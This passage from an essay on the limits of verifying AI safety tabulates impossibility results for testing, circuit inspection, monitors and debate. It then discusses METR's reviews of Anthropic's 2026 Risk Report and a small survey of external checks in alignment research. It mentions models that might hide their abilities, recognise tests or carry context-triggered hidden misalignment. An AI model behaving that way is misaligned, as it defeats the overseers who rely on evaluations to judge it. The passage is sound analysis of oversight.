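| After n clean tests, failure rates up to about 3/n remain possible | The overseer sees only passes and failures | True of ordinary testing | Output probabilities or the code can reveal rarer failures |
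| Finding the smallest circuit behind a behaviour is NP-hard | The circuit must be the smallest | A choice of definition | A quick search finds larger circuits that also work |
| Some circuits hide behaviour from every efficient inspector | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Unproven, but supported by well-studied assumptions | That proof fails, and efficient inspection might be possible |
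| A contrarian system falsifies every prediction | It learns the final prediction before acting | Depends on the system | A sealed prediction can be right |
| A system can't prove an equally strong successor safe | It may rely only on its own axioms | A design choice | People can vouch for a fixed proof checker |
| A monitor can enforce only safety properties | It sees one run and can only halt it | A design choice | Editing actions enforces some liveness rules |
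| A regulator needs enough different responses | Under any one response, different disturbances have different outcomes | False if a stop button always works | One response can deal with every disturbance |
| Debate can settle every problem in PSPACE | Perfect debaters and a reliable judge | Not true of current models | Weaker guarantees, for fewer problems |

Overseers can't change whether P equals NP, but they can change several of the other assumptions through system design. Each change has drawbacks, and the drawbacks add up. A coding agent that can run only programs with safety proofs, and must get every action approved, may be too slow or too limited to be worth using. Yampolskiy argues that as AI systems become more capable, they gain autonomy and people lose control, so people have to sacrifice some capability to keep some control. This is plausible, but these theorems don't establish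 how much capability people would have to give up, which is an engineering question.

### Why the evidence falls short today

The evidence that leading models are safe has weaknesses that have little to do with these theorems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assess that argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess is that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

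Undecidability can't explain this verdict, because Anthropic doesn't claim a perfect guarantee and uses terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The limitations it acknowledges are gaps in what it knows about its own models. The models might be better at hiding their abilities than Anthropic believes, or might recognise tests more often than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly with scale.

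Anthropic acknowledges that some misalignment might appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than it expects, a limitation that does resemble a theorem. The program with a secret password is the extreme case of this, but it doesn't show how often training produces such systems. For hidden misalignment that isn't limited to particular contexts, Anthropic relies partly on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial. More evidence of this kind could raise or lower the estimated risk without contradicting any limit result.

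Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, reviewers received additional non-public material. They still judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low.

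Independent checks seem to be rare in alignment research more generally. In a pilot sample of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an outside check of its main result, such as an audit or a replication by another team. The sample is tiny and one person did all the coding, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check only goes up to 27.8%. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations.
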